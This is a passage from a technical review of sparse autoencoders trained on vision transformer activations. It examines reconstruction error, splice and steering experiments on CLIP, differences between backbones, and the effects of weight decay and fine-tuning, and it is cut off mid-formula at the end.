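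An L1 penalty discourages this kind of cancellation, although it also causes shrinkage. Two leaning features need more total strength than a single aligned one to produce the same vector (20 instead of 10 in the example). An L1 penalty therefore favours the single feature, while TopK doesn't because it doesn't penalise strength. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to a TopK SAE on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in other runs rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. BatchTopK, which is common in work on vision transformers, showed the same instability as TopK in the language models.

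### Removing the dominant component before training

Delisle and Tan propose, as a remedy, keeping the first principal component away from the SAE. They subtract the mean activation, compute the component's direction $v_1$, and remove the part $(v_1 \cdot x)\,v_1$ from each activation. The SAE learns to reconstruct only what is left. They add the removed part and the mean back to the reconstruction before it returns to the model, so that later layers still receive the large values they need. This requires one extra number per activation.

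In the language models where important features had been unstable, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside the first component by 0.8–33.9%, depending on the model, because the SAE no longer used features for the dominant direction. Even without retraining the SAE, excluding features that point even slightly along the first component from the ranking made 77.5–96% of the remaining top 50 recur.

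Rescaling the activations can also narrow the gap between the two error measures. For one published GPT-2 dictionary, the FVU outside the first component was 10.9 times the total FVU on the original activations, but 1.03 times the total after centring each activation and scaling it to a fixed length. Some vision studies, including work by Stevens and colleagues, scale patch activations to length one before training, so their FVUs may be less misleading than those computed on raw activations.

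For DINOv2-base, removing the first component helped much less than in the most affected language models. The FVU outside the component fell from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of features across the whole dictionary that recurred in another run dropped from 28.8% to 16.6%. Delisle and Tan didn't rank the vision features by importance or measure classification, so their finding of unstable rankings applies only to language models. In vision, their experiment shows that a low total FVU can hide a large error, but it is still unknown whether that error contains anything the classifier needs.

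## How large is the gap when it is measured?

A *splice test* is the direct way to find out whether an SAE's error contains anything the classifier needs. A researcher runs each test image through the ViT up to the SAE's layer, replaces the activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers as usual, and measures the change in accuracy or loss over the whole test set. In splice tests on CLIP, accuracy has fallen by anywhere from half a percentage point to 20 points. In the same experiments, researchers also tried to measure how much accuracy a better choice of features could add. They found gains of more than 21 points, but most of those gains don't come from the SAE.

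### Splice tests on CLIP

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, used two frozen CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide. For each model and dataset, they trained a separate TopK SAE with 3,072 features on CLS activations from unlabelled images, setting $k = 64$ for ViT-B/32 and $k = 256$ for ViT-B/16. The datasets were CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). Classification was zero-shot, and the splice replaced the CLS activation after the last block.

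| Dataset and model | Original accuracy | With reconstruction | Change in points | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, B/32 | 61.07% | 58.22% | −2.85 | 95% |
| CIFAR-100, B/16 | 63.96% | 63.42% | −0.54 | 99% |
| CUB-200, B/32 | 51.76% | 48.08% | −3.68 | 93% |
| CUB-200, B/16 | 55.06% | 51.43% | −3.63 | 93% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B/32 | 56.64% | 36.33% | −20.31 | 64% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, B/16 | 61.08% | 54.84% | −6.24 | 90% |

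The last column puts the losses on a common scale. If an SAE turned every activation into the same vector, the model would assign every image to the same class. Its accuracy would then be about 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on the other two datasets, so the comparison uses these values as floors.

The FVUs of these SAEs lay between 0.12 and 0.30. At an FVU of 0.25, the error is half as large as the activation's distance from the mean, which is far too large for the bound on the margin to guarantee anything. Within this range of FVUs, the loss of accuracy varied from half a point to 20 points, so the FVU alone does not reliably predict how much accuracy a splice will lose. B/16 may have lost less accuracy because its larger $k$ let its SAEs use four times as many features per image.

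These figures don't show that the SAEs discard class information in particular, because any error of that length might lower accuracy somewhat. The natural control would be to add a random error of the same length to each activation, but Chatzoudis and colleagues don't include one. Accuracy also reflects only the net change. If a splice corrects 300 predictions and makes 300 others wrong, accuracy stays the same even though 600 predictions have changed.

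Replacing the CLS activation at every layer, instead of only the last, reduced accuracy further on Tiny-ImageNet with B/32, to 30.56%. On CIFAR-100 with B/16, however, accuracy was 64.05%, slightly above the original accuracy. One likely reason is that the patch tokens stayed intact, so later attention layers could copy information from them back into the CLS token.

### Steering with all active features

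Chatzoudis and colleagues then used the SAE to change activations instead of replacing them. Their method, Visual Sparse Steering, multiplies all the active features of an image by the same factor $\gamma > 1$, decodes the result, and subtracts the ordinary reconstruction. It adds the difference to the original activation with a weight $\lambda$. Writing $D$ for the decoder,

$$v = D(\gamma z) - D(z), \qquad x_{\mathrm{new}} = x + \lambda v .$$

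A final step rescales $x_{\mathrm{new}}$ to the length of $x$. The method uses no labels and doesn't change CLIP's weights.

Steering raised the accuracy of both ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 on all three main datasets. The gains were largest on CIFAR-100, at 3.45 points for B/32 and 4.12 for B/16, followed by Tiny-ImageNet (1.50 and 1.84) and CUB-200 (0.93 and 1.08). On six further datasets, each with its own SAE, B/32 gained between 0.48 and 3.04 points. ViT-L/14 gained between 0.94 and 1.76 points on the three main datasets. Steering worked best at the last layer alone. On CIFAR-100 with B/16, steering the last three layers lowered accuracy to 59.36%, below that of the unsteered model.

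Chatzoudis and colleagues also proved what this operation does. The decoder's offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ cancels in the subtraction, which leaves $v = (\gamma - 1)(\hat{x} - b_{\mathrm{pre}})$. With $\varepsilon = \hat{x} - x$ for the reconstruction error and $\alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1)$, this gives

$$x + \lambda v = x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + \alpha\,\varepsilon .$$

Training starts $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ at the dataset's mean activation, $\mu$. If it stays there, steering pushes each activation $x$ directly away from $\mu$ and adds an error of length $\alpha\sqrt{\mathrm{FVU}}\,\lVert x - \mu\rVert$, where FVU is the value for that single image.

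The right-hand side depends on the features only through the reconstruction error. Two SAEs with the same offset and perfect reconstructions would steer every image in the same way, even if one had features for beaks and wheels and the other had features no person could interpret. The gains from uniform amplification therefore can't show that any individual feature is relevant to the task.

The formula also explains why steering can work where the splice fails. A splice puts the whole error into the activation, while steering keeps $x$ and adds both the error and an amplified deviation from the mean. On Tiny-ImageNet with B/32, the splice lost 20.31 points, while steering with the same kind of SAE gained 1.50.

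### Why moving away from the mean helps

If we ignore normalisation and treat the remaining layers as linear, the zero-shot score of a class with text embedding $t_c$ splits into two parts:

$$x \cdot t_c = b_{\mathrm{pre}} \cdot t_c + (x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) \cdot t_c .$$

The first part is the same for every image, so it acts as a fixed preference for some class names over others. Steering multiplies the second part by $1 + \alpha$ and leaves the first unchanged. For example, if the fixed preference favours "lawn mower" over "tractor" by 0.5 and the evidence in an image favours "tractor" by 0.3, the model answers "lawn mower". With $\alpha = 1.05$, the evidence grows to about 0.62 and the answer becomes "tractor". In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the accuracy of B/32 on tractors rose from 55% to 80%, and the most common error that steering corrected was "lawn mower".

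The best settings on CIFAR-100 with B/32 ($\lambda = 2.1$, $\gamma = 1.5$) also give a value of 1.05. Since the overall length of the activation doesn't affect the prediction, we can divide the steered activation by 2.05. This gives $x - 0.51\,b_{\mathrm{pre}} + 0.51\,\varepsilon$, which is the original activation minus about half the offset, plus about half the error.

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, had already proposed subtracting half the mean image embedding and half the mean text embedding, without any SAE. They derived the rule from CLIP's training loss, which uses mismatched image-text pairs. Ordinary zero-shot classification ignores these pairs, and the subtraction approximates their effect. They estimated the means from 100 unlabelled images.

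With B/32, this shift raised accuracy from 63.9% to 65.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 61.6% on ImageNet, but lowered it from 58.6% to 57.5% on a dataset of car models. A variant that averages the shifted and unshifted scores raised B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 67.7% to 71.1%. Both of those figures use several altered copies of each test image. The gains aren't strictly comparable with those of Chatzoudis and colleagues, because the starting accuracies differ and Zhou and colleagues also shift the text embeddings. Still, a shift away from the mean can raise CLIP's accuracy by a similar amount without sparse autoencoder features.

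The cleanest comparison would be to steer with $\alpha(x - \mu)$ in place of the SAE's vector, using the same images and prompts. Chatzoudis and colleagues don't list this among their baselines, but they do report a related one that replaces the activation with an amplified reconstruction, $D(1.5z)$. This uses the same features as the ordinary reconstruction but lies further from the offset. It was more accurate than the ordinary reconstruction in all six settings, by 1.3 to 4.5 points. On CIFAR-100, where the ordinary reconstruction lowered accuracy, the amplified one raised it by 1.62 and 2.85 points over the original model.

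Varying the SAE also made little difference to accuracy, even when the steering vectors were quite different. Across 13 combinations of dictionary size and $k$, accuracy with B/32 stayed between 64.10% and 64.61%, as one would expect if the choice of features hardly mattered. The average cosine similarity between the steering vectors from two SAEs ranged from 0.14 to 0.96, which is more variation than the simple account predicts. If the offset were at the mean, the FVU were 0.25 and the error were perpendicular to the SAE's contribution, each steering vector would lie 30 degrees from $x - \mu$. Two such vectors could be at most 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity would be at least 0.5. Some of the learned offsets may have drifted away from the mean, or some of the SAEs may have reconstructed badly.

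Chatzoudis and colleagues offer another experiment as evidence that the features are essential. Setting all the active features to zero reduced accuracy from 62.69% to 1.71% on CIFAR-100 and from 39.49% to 16.11% on Tiny-ImageNet. However, reconstructions differ from one another only through their active features, so removing all of them would ruin the reconstruction whatever the individual features represented. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the features are needed for classification.

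### Selective steering and the neighbours' labels

To estimate how much accuracy a better choice of features could add, Chatzoudis and colleagues built a selective version of their method. For each test image, it uses DINOv2 to find the 50 most similar images in the training set. It divides these neighbours into a positive group, which shares the most common label, and a negative group with all the others. In one variant the labels are CLIP's own predictions, and in the other they are the true labels. The method averages the sparse codes in each group and steers the test image along the decoded difference:

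$$\bar{v} = (\gamma - 1)\sum_i \big(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\big)\, d_i .$$

Features more active in the positive group get a positive weight, and those more active in the negative group get a negative one. With true labels, this weighting raised B/16's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 21.44 points, to 85.40%, compared with a gain of 4.12 points from uniform steering. Chatzoudis and colleagues infer a "reconstruction-vs-task saliency gap", their name for the reconstruction-task gap. They interpret it to mean that the dictionary already contains the useful features and that the main obstacle is picking them out.

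Their own baseline without an SAE gained 20.16 points in the same setting, which undermines most of this inference. The baseline uses the same neighbours and labels, but it averages the CLIP embeddings in each group and steers along the difference between the two averages.

| Gain over unsteered CLIP, in points | CIFAR-100 B/32 | CIFAR-100 B/16 | CUB-200 B/32 | CUB-200 B/16 | Tiny-ImageNet B/32 | Tiny-ImageNet B/16 |
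|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, no SAE | 20.78 | 20.16 | 4.66 | 6.45 | 23.74 | 22.99 |
| True labels, SAE | 20.88 | 21.44 | 7.08 | 6.85 | 16.63 | 20.47 |
| Predicted labels, no SAE | 16.15 | 15.01 | −3.87 | −1.11 | 17.42 | 15.71 |
| Predicted labels, SAE | 16.04 | 15.18 | 1.05 | 1.96 | 15.48 | 15.84 |

The near-agreement on CIFAR-100 follows from the algebra. Each neighbour's decoded code equals $x - b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \varepsilon$, so the difference between the group averages is

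$$\sum_i \big(\bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-}\big)\, d_i = (\bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-}) + (\bar{\varepsilon}^{+} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{-}) .$$

The first bracket is the direction between the two groups in the model's activations, and the second is the error that remains after averaging. If the SAE reconstructs well, decoding the difference between sparse codes recovers the difference between activations. Selecting features then adds no information beyond what was already in the neighbours and their labels.

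The neighbours DINOv2 finds are training images that probably belong to the same class as the test image, so their true labels nearly reveal the correct answer. Mixing the neighbours' embeddings into the test image's embedding, without any steering, gained 15.36 points on CIFAR-100 with B/32. A majority vote among the neighbours' labels would be a useful further baseline because it would show how much of the accuracy requires CLIP.

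The SAE may still contribute something on CUB-200. With predicted labels, steering without an SAE lowered accuracy, while steering with one raised it slightly, a difference of 4.92 points for B/32 and 3.07 for B/16. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct may be mostly noise here, in which case leaving it out would improve the steering direction. On Tiny-ImageNet with B/32, where the splice did the most damage, the SAE version gained 7.11 points less with true labels than the version without an SAE. The two versions differ only in the reconstruction error and possibly in the strength of the steering. None of these accuracy differences measures how well the SAE's strongest features match the ones the classifier needs.

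An even larger figure comes from a test that gives the method the true class of each test image. For each class, Chatzoudis and colleagues took the ten images that CLIP classified most confidently, averaged their sparse codes, and steered each test image towards the average for its true class. Accuracy rose to 97.5% on CIFAR-100, 90.1% on Tiny-ImageNet and 91.04% on CUB-200. This shows that the decoder can express directions that separate the classes. But because the method used the true class, the difference between 97.5% and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure what better feature selection could achieve.

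### One SAE for several datasets

The experiments described so far used a separate SAE for each dataset. Chatzoudis and colleagues also trained one SAE on the combined training images of CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB-200, and used it for steering on all three datasets.

| Dataset | FVU of shared SAE | Change for B/32 | Change for B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | about 0.21 | +3.56 | +4.26 |
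| Tiny-ImageNet | about 0.44 | +3.09 | +2.75 |
| CUB-200 | about 1.93 | −2.95 | −5.84 |

An FVU of 1.93 means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the mean, even though the SAE's training data included bird photographs. CUB-200 has far fewer training images than the other two datasets, so the birds had little influence on the dictionary. The birds also resemble one another, so their variance is small and the same absolute error produces a higher FVU.

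The results fit the formula for steering, in which a larger FVU means a larger error term. But the FVU doesn't determine the gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, the shared SAE had an FVU of 0.44 and gained 3.09 points with B/32, while the dataset's own SAE had an FVU of at most 0.30 and gained 1.50.

Chatzoudis and colleagues used the FVU as a reliability gate for steering. They chose a threshold from the FVUs of individual CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet training images. If a test image's FVU is above the threshold, the gate leaves its activation unchanged, so CLIP classifies it as usual. On six datasets not used to train the shared SAE, ungated steering with B/32 raised accuracy on three and lowered it on the other three. Accuracy fell most on a set of aircraft photographs, from 24.87% to 18.57%. With the threshold at the 99.5th percentile, only 0.21% of the aircraft images were steered, and accuracy returned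 to 24.87%.

The gate works mainly by switching steering off. On Caltech101, a set of images of everyday objects, steering without the gate raised accuracy by 1.19 points. The gate blocked steering on about two thirds of the images, and the gain fell to 0.25 points. The figures for Tiny-ImageNet are inconsistent. The gate blocked steering on 0.66% of images, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than without the gate. Blocking steering on 0.66% of images can change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two figures must come from different settings or contain an error.

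An image with a low FVU passes the gate even if its active features are irrelevant to its class. Because the gate checks only reconstruction, it can prevent some harmful steering without narrowing the gap between reconstruction and task performance.

### When a replacement improves the model

Replacing a model's original activation with an SAE's reconstruction can lower the model's loss. An SAE trained on ImageNet, using late CLS activations from CLIP's "Large" ViT, explained only 86% of the variance, but the model's contrastive loss on ImageNet was lower with the reconstruction. The loss was already lower within the first 40,000 training activations.

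There are larger gains in accuracy from a related method. A *transcoder* reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse code, and so replaces a computation instead of a stored activation. Largely the same team, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained transcoders that also use features from earlier layers. They substituted these for MLPs in CLIP, and measured zero-shot accuracy again. The results on CIFAR-100, over three ways of enforcing sparsity, depended strongly on which tokens and layers they replaced:

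| MLP outputs replaced | B/32 (original 61.65%) | B/16 (original 65.97%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLS token, all 12 blocks | 61.33–61.74% | 65.38–66.04% |
| Patch tokens, last five blocks | 61.51–63.18% | 65.48–67.24% |
| All tokens, all 12 blocks | 48.41–51.12% | 56.72–62.45% |

Replacing the MLP outputs for patch tokens in the last five blocks raised accuracy by up to 1.53 points with B/32 and 1.27 with B/16. Replacing everything lowered B/32's accuracy by more than ten points, because each block then received the accumulated errors of the blocks before it.

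The CLS result looks much better than the splice results, but it comes from a smaller intervention. A splice replaces the whole activation, including everything earlier blocks added to it, whereas a transcoder replaces only what the MLP adds and leaves the existing activation and the attention output unchanged. An FVU of 0.1 on the MLP's output can therefore be a much smaller error than an FVU of 0.1 on the whole activation.

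A replacement might improve accuracy because the dataset is narrower than the model's training data. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts, so its activations have to encode many distinctions that never matter for CIFAR-100. An SAE or transcoder trained only on CIFAR-100 learns how those images vary and tends to leave out the rest, which helps if the rest is mostly noise for this task. If this explanation is right, the improvement should shrink when researchers train the replacement on broader data.

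A reconstruction can also lower the loss by making the model less confident, without improving its predictions. Suppose a model chooses between two classes and is right on 90% of images, always with a logit margin of 4 for the class it chooses. Its average cross-entropy loss is 0.42, nearly all of it from the confident mistakes. If a reconstruction pulls every activation towards the mean and halves the margins, the loss falls to 0.33, but every prediction stays the same. L1 penalties and TopK can both have this effect, since they tend to make reconstructions less extreme than the originals. Distinguishing this effect from a real improvement requires measuring accuracy and the number of changed predictions as well as loss.

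## Do the features depend on what the vision transformer was trained to do?

CLIP learned from captions, which often name the objects in a picture, so its activations probably suited classification even before an SAE was trained on them. A backbone trained differently may hold less class information, or hold it in a form that a sparse code doesn't separate well. In the first controlled comparison of backbones, the choice of backbone affected most measures of SAE quality more than the SAE's own settings did. Training the backbone further on a task can leave most features intact or make the SAE's existing dictionary useless, depending on how much the activations change.

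### Sixty SAEs on five backbones

In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five "Base" ViTs covering four kinds of pretraining. They scored the SAEs on seven metrics and calculated how much of the variance in each metric came from the backbone and how much from the SAE's hyperparameters. The backbone explained more than 60% of the variance on five metrics, and more than 90% on three of those. The hyperparameters mattered more than the backbone only for reconstruction error.

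These percentages depend on which backbones and settings a study includes. Suppose two backbones have average scores of 0.2 and 0.8, and the hyperparameters move each score up or down by 0.1. The variance between backbones is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.01, so the backbone explains 90% of the total. If more extreme hyperparameters moved the scores by 0.3, the backbone would explain only 50%. Still, the results give little reason to expect an SAE recipe that scores well on one backbone to score well on another.

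The backbone can also dominate a score when it is used to calculate that score. Monosemanticity scores rate how similar the images that activate a feature are, so they depend on which model's activations are used to measure similarity. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs on DINOv2 with SAEs on VideoMAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. When similarity was measured with each backbone's own activations, the VideoMAE features scored about 0.97 and the DINOv2 features between 0.32 and 0.37. When it was measured with CLIP for both, every score was 0.67 or 0.68. Any metric in ViSAEBench that relies on the backbone's own activations could have the same problem.

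Noise is another concern. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard benchmark for SAEs on language models, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its metrics. The other metrics gave noisier results than expected when Chanin scored the same SAE with different random seeds. Such noise can't explain a backbone share of 90%, because it would blur the differences between backbones. But a metric can give the same result every time and still be misleading, as the VideoMAE scores are.

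### Masked autoencoders

The sharpest difference in ViSAEBench is between the masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the pixels of hidden patches, and the other four backbones. SAE features from MAE had no spatial structure beyond chance at any setting Gohil and colleagues tried, while features from the other four had a lot. Roughly speaking, a feature has spatial structure if the patches that activate it lie together, such as those covering a bird's wing.

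Class information is also hard to extract from MAE activations. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compares classifiers trained on frozen backbones. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, a classifier that read the CLS token reached 28.9% accuracy with MAE and 80.8% with BEiT, another self-supervised ViT. On a dataset of car models, the figures were 16.6% and 57.3%. Reading the average patch token instead lowered MAE's accuracy on birds to 19.4% and raised BEiT's to 88.3%. Balestriero and LeCun's experiments with pixels suggest that this is because the information that helps most with reconstructing an image is often of little use for classifying it.

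MAE's patch activations contain some information about where objects are, even though the SAE features lack spatial structure. In the same study, a method that learns which patches to read reached a foreground coverage of 55.4% with MAE, compared with 12.6% for random patches and 33.3% for a baseline that reflects only the usual position of objects.

An SAE can make class information easier to use, though it can't add any that the activations lack. In the video study, classifiers for human actions were more accurate with SAE features than with raw activations, for both DINOv2 and VideoMAE.

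### What a correlation of −0.70 means

Gohil and colleagues also compared reconstruction error with how well downstream task performance is preserved. Across backbones, the Spearman rank correlation between the two was −0.70. They call this a substantial divergence and conclude that reconstruction error alone isn't enough to compare vision SAEs.

The meaning of the minus sign depends on whether a higher task score is better or worse, which the abstract doesn't specify. If a higher score means the task is better preserved, backbones with larger errors preserve less of it, which would be the expected relationship, though an imperfect one. If the score measures lost accuracy, backbones with larger errors lose less, which would reverse the expected relationship. The word "divergence" fits a reversal better, but the number is compatible with both.

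The correlation is also weak evidence. If it compares the averages of five backbones, there are 120 possible orderings, and 28 of them (23%) give a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative. Calculating it over all 60 SAEs wouldn't help much, because SAEs on the same backbone aren't independent evidence about backbones. The warning about reconstruction error still holds, because Delisle and Tan showed that massive activations can make one backbone's FVU look tiny.

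Monosemanticity also did not predict fine-grained classification performance. A feature that is active only on striped wings may be perfectly consistent, but it doesn't help distinguish two species that both have striped wings.

### Weight decay

The features depend on training settings as well as training objectives. *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry* describes 64 ViT-Tiny models trained on traffic signs with varied hyperparameters. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, had the largest influence on the SAEs. When only weight decay varied, the SAEs reused the same small set of features below a sharp threshold near 0.01 and used a diverse set above it.

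The study also measured how much of the classifier's cross-entropy loss a splice preserves. The usual formula for this recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{removed}} - L_{\mathrm{spliced}}}{L_{\mathrm{removed}} - L_{\mathrm{original}}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{removed}}$ is the loss after setting the activation to zero or to its mean. A value of one means that the splice does no damage. In deep layers, recovery tended to be better for SAEs with higher monosemanticity and fewer dead features.

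Weight decay may improve both interpretability and task preservation independently, so this correlation doesn't show that more interpretable features preserve the task better. Weight decay may also affect the recovery score directly by changing the size of the logits. Suppose a splice raises the loss from 0.2 to 0.5. Recovery is 90% if removing the activation raises the loss to 3.2, but 95% if removing it raises the loss to 6.2, even though the splice did the same damage. The correlation doesn't contradict ViSAEBench either, because recovery measures whether a reconstruction preserves what the model already does, while fine-grained classification requires features that separate similar classes.

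A synthetic experiment in *Complete or Sparse* (2026) suggests how weight decay could help. A fixed network scrambled five hidden variables, and an encoder and a linear classifier were trained together to sort the results into 100 classes. Ideally, each coordinate of the encoder's output would match one hidden variable. Among the runs that came close to this, the median number of training steps fell from 640,000 without weight decay to 297,000 at a weight decay of 0.01 and 133,500 at 0.03. If something similar happens in a ViT, weight decay would push separate factors into separate directions, which an SAE could find more easily. But this encoder was a small artificial network, so the link to traffic signs is a guess.

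The threshold may seldom matter for well-known backbones. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.3, thirty times the threshold. That paper's own ViTs, trained with 10% of the labels wrong, also changed internally well above 0.01. The directions that responded most to memorised images became more distinct as weight decay rose from 0.05 to 0.6, with a big jump around 0.3. Weight decay values aren't directly comparable between studies, though. In common optimisers, each step shrinks the weights by the weight decay times the learning rate, so the total effect also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

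### Class-specific features grow during training

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* that class-specific features became more common as training proceeded, as expected if training on labels shapes the features. They trained a ViT-Tiny on ImageNet for 300 epochs, reaching 72.55% accuracy, and fitted separate SAEs with 960 features each to the CLS activations at many combinations of epoch and layer. They called a feature class-specific if its activation for the second-highest class was less than half its activation for the highest.

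| Epoch | Active features | Class-specific | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 70 | 8% |
| 100 | 959 | 259 | 27% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 401 | 31% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 461 | 33% |

Most of the increase in the share came in the first 100 epochs. (The later totals exceed 960, so they must combine features from more than one layer.) Järve and colleagues also tracked the layer at which each feature was easiest to detect. This layer shifted mainly early in training and mostly towards the input, by up to about 2.5 layers on average. At most 4% of the features from any one epoch and layer moved deeper. Features in deep layers settled earlier and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

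Class-specific features predict the label, but the classification head may not use them. Their number also depends on the dictionary's size, since 960 features can't include one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. On a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, deep-layer features concentrated on fewer labels, and Järve and colleagues suggest that dictionary size may explain the difference. They studied only models trained from scratch with labels, not finished models adapted to a new task.

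### Testing PatchSAE's features by class

Lim and colleagues studied adaptation with PatchSAE, their SAE for CLIP ViT-B/16. They first tested whether its features matter for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. For each class, they counted the training-image patches on which each feature was active and listed the $k$ most frequent features. They then replaced CLIP's layer-11 activations with reconstructions that used either only the listed features or all the others.

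Accuracy was 68.25% with the original activations, 64.82% with all the features, and 0.1% with no features, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Adding more of a class's listed features to the reconstruction raised accuracy, and removing more of them lowered it. Random features and features that were frequent across the whole dataset had little effect until Lim and colleagues changed a large number of them.

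The random features are a weak control. On average, about 149 of the 49,152 features are active on a token, so 100 random features include only about 0.3 active ones, and removing them usually changes nothing. The features that are frequent across the dataset are a better control because they are often active. Removing them has only a small effect, which suggests that the features typical of a class matter more than other common ones.

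However, the list of features for each image depends on its true class. If a hen's reconstruction contains only features that are common in pictures of hens, the choice of features already gives some information about the class. Removing those features also puts "hen" in particular at a disadvantage. Using the list for a wrong class would show whether the prediction depends on the image or the list. The experiment shows that the reconstruction carries class information, but it probably exaggerates how well a few features could identify a class if they were chosen without the label.

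### Adaptation with learned prompts

Lim and colleagues then examined MaPLe, a method that adapts CLIP without changing its weights. MaPLe adds trainable tokens to the input and first few layers of both the image and the text encoder, and trains them on a few labelled examples per class. For each of 11 datasets, it learned from half of the classes. Lim and colleagues applied the same SAE before and after adaptation and compared the most active features of each class. This table gives some of their results for the classes used in training:

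| Dataset | CLIP accuracy | MaPLe accuracy | Features high before and after | High to low | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 69.88% | 73.80% | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Flowers102 | 56.32% | 88.07% | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DTD (textures) | 53.12% | 75.17% | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.61% | 73.07% | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 |

The feature counts are averages per class. On Flowers102, accuracy rose by almost 32 points while the top features hardly changed. MaPLe also classified more accurately than CLIP when both had the same number of features available. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly changes how existing features map to classes.

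Accuracy on the flower classes that MaPLe didn't train on supports this conclusion. It fell slightly, from 69.26% to 68.41%, whereas we would expect it to rise if the image encoder had become better at perceiving flowers in general. Part of the remapping is built into the method. The new tokens in the text encoder change the class embeddings, which serve as CLIP's classification head, so predictions can change even if every image feature stays the same.

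EuroSAT is the main exception. On average, 4.1 features per class went from low to high activity, and in one class that Lim and colleagues examined closely, some of these features were specific to that class. Satellite images probably differ more from CLIP's usual photographs than pictures of flowers do, so adaptation may have to change what the image encoder detects.

The count may also miss some changes. It includes only features that move between the highest ranks and much lower ones, so it leaves out moderate shifts. More importantly, the SAE was trained on the original CLIP, so if adaptation adds something along a direction missing from the dictionary, it ends up in the reconstruction error and not in a new feature. Lim and colleagues checked for this by training another SAE on MaPLe after adaptation to ImageNet, and the masking experiments gave consistent results. But adaptation to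 ImageNet changed CLIP little, so this doesn't settle whether the original SAE captures all the changes on EuroSAT.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to CLIP

In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues measured the effect of ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the image encoder's weights. They trained a TopK SAE with 2,048 features and $k = 16$ on the image embeddings of CLIP ViT-B/16, then applied it unchanged to versions of the model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

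They also compared the embeddings directly with centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of $X$ and $Y$ are a set of images' centred embeddings in two models, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is one if the two sets of embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. Feature overlap is the number of features active in both models divided by the number active in at least one, averaged over images.

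| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average on four altered test sets | CKA with original | FVU of old SAE | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3% | 59.5% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

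The altered test sets include sketches and other unusual images of ImageNet classes. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models. The L2 penalty adds a multiple of $\lVert r - r_0 \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $r_0$ is the image's original embedding and $r$ is its current embedding.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the old SAE reconstructs the embeddings less accurately than their mean would. Morelli and colleagues also say that fine-tuning erases about 80% of the original concepts, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Each image has 16 active features in both models, so an overlap of 0.19 means that about five of them, or 32%, are shared. Even fine-tuning with the L2 penalty, which barely changed the geometry, left only about 13 shared features (an overlap of 0.67). Small changes may be enough to swap features near the TopK cutoff.

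A missing feature may also still exist in a different direction. The old encoder detects each feature along a fixed direction, so it would miss a "ladder" feature that fine-tuning had rotated far enough. A CKA of 0.40 rules out a simple rotation of the whole space, but fine-tuning could still have stretched some directions more than others without losing any information. Testing whether a concept is gone would require training a new SAE or a classifier on the new embeddings.

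### Fine-tuning with the old features

Morelli and colleagues propose SAE-FT as a way to keep the old dictionary valid. The SAE stays fixed while the image encoder learns. Let $s_0$ and $s$ be an image's sparse codes before and during fine-tuning, $W_d$ the matrix of decoder directions, and $p$ the number of features. The loss, apart from an overall weight on the two penalties, is

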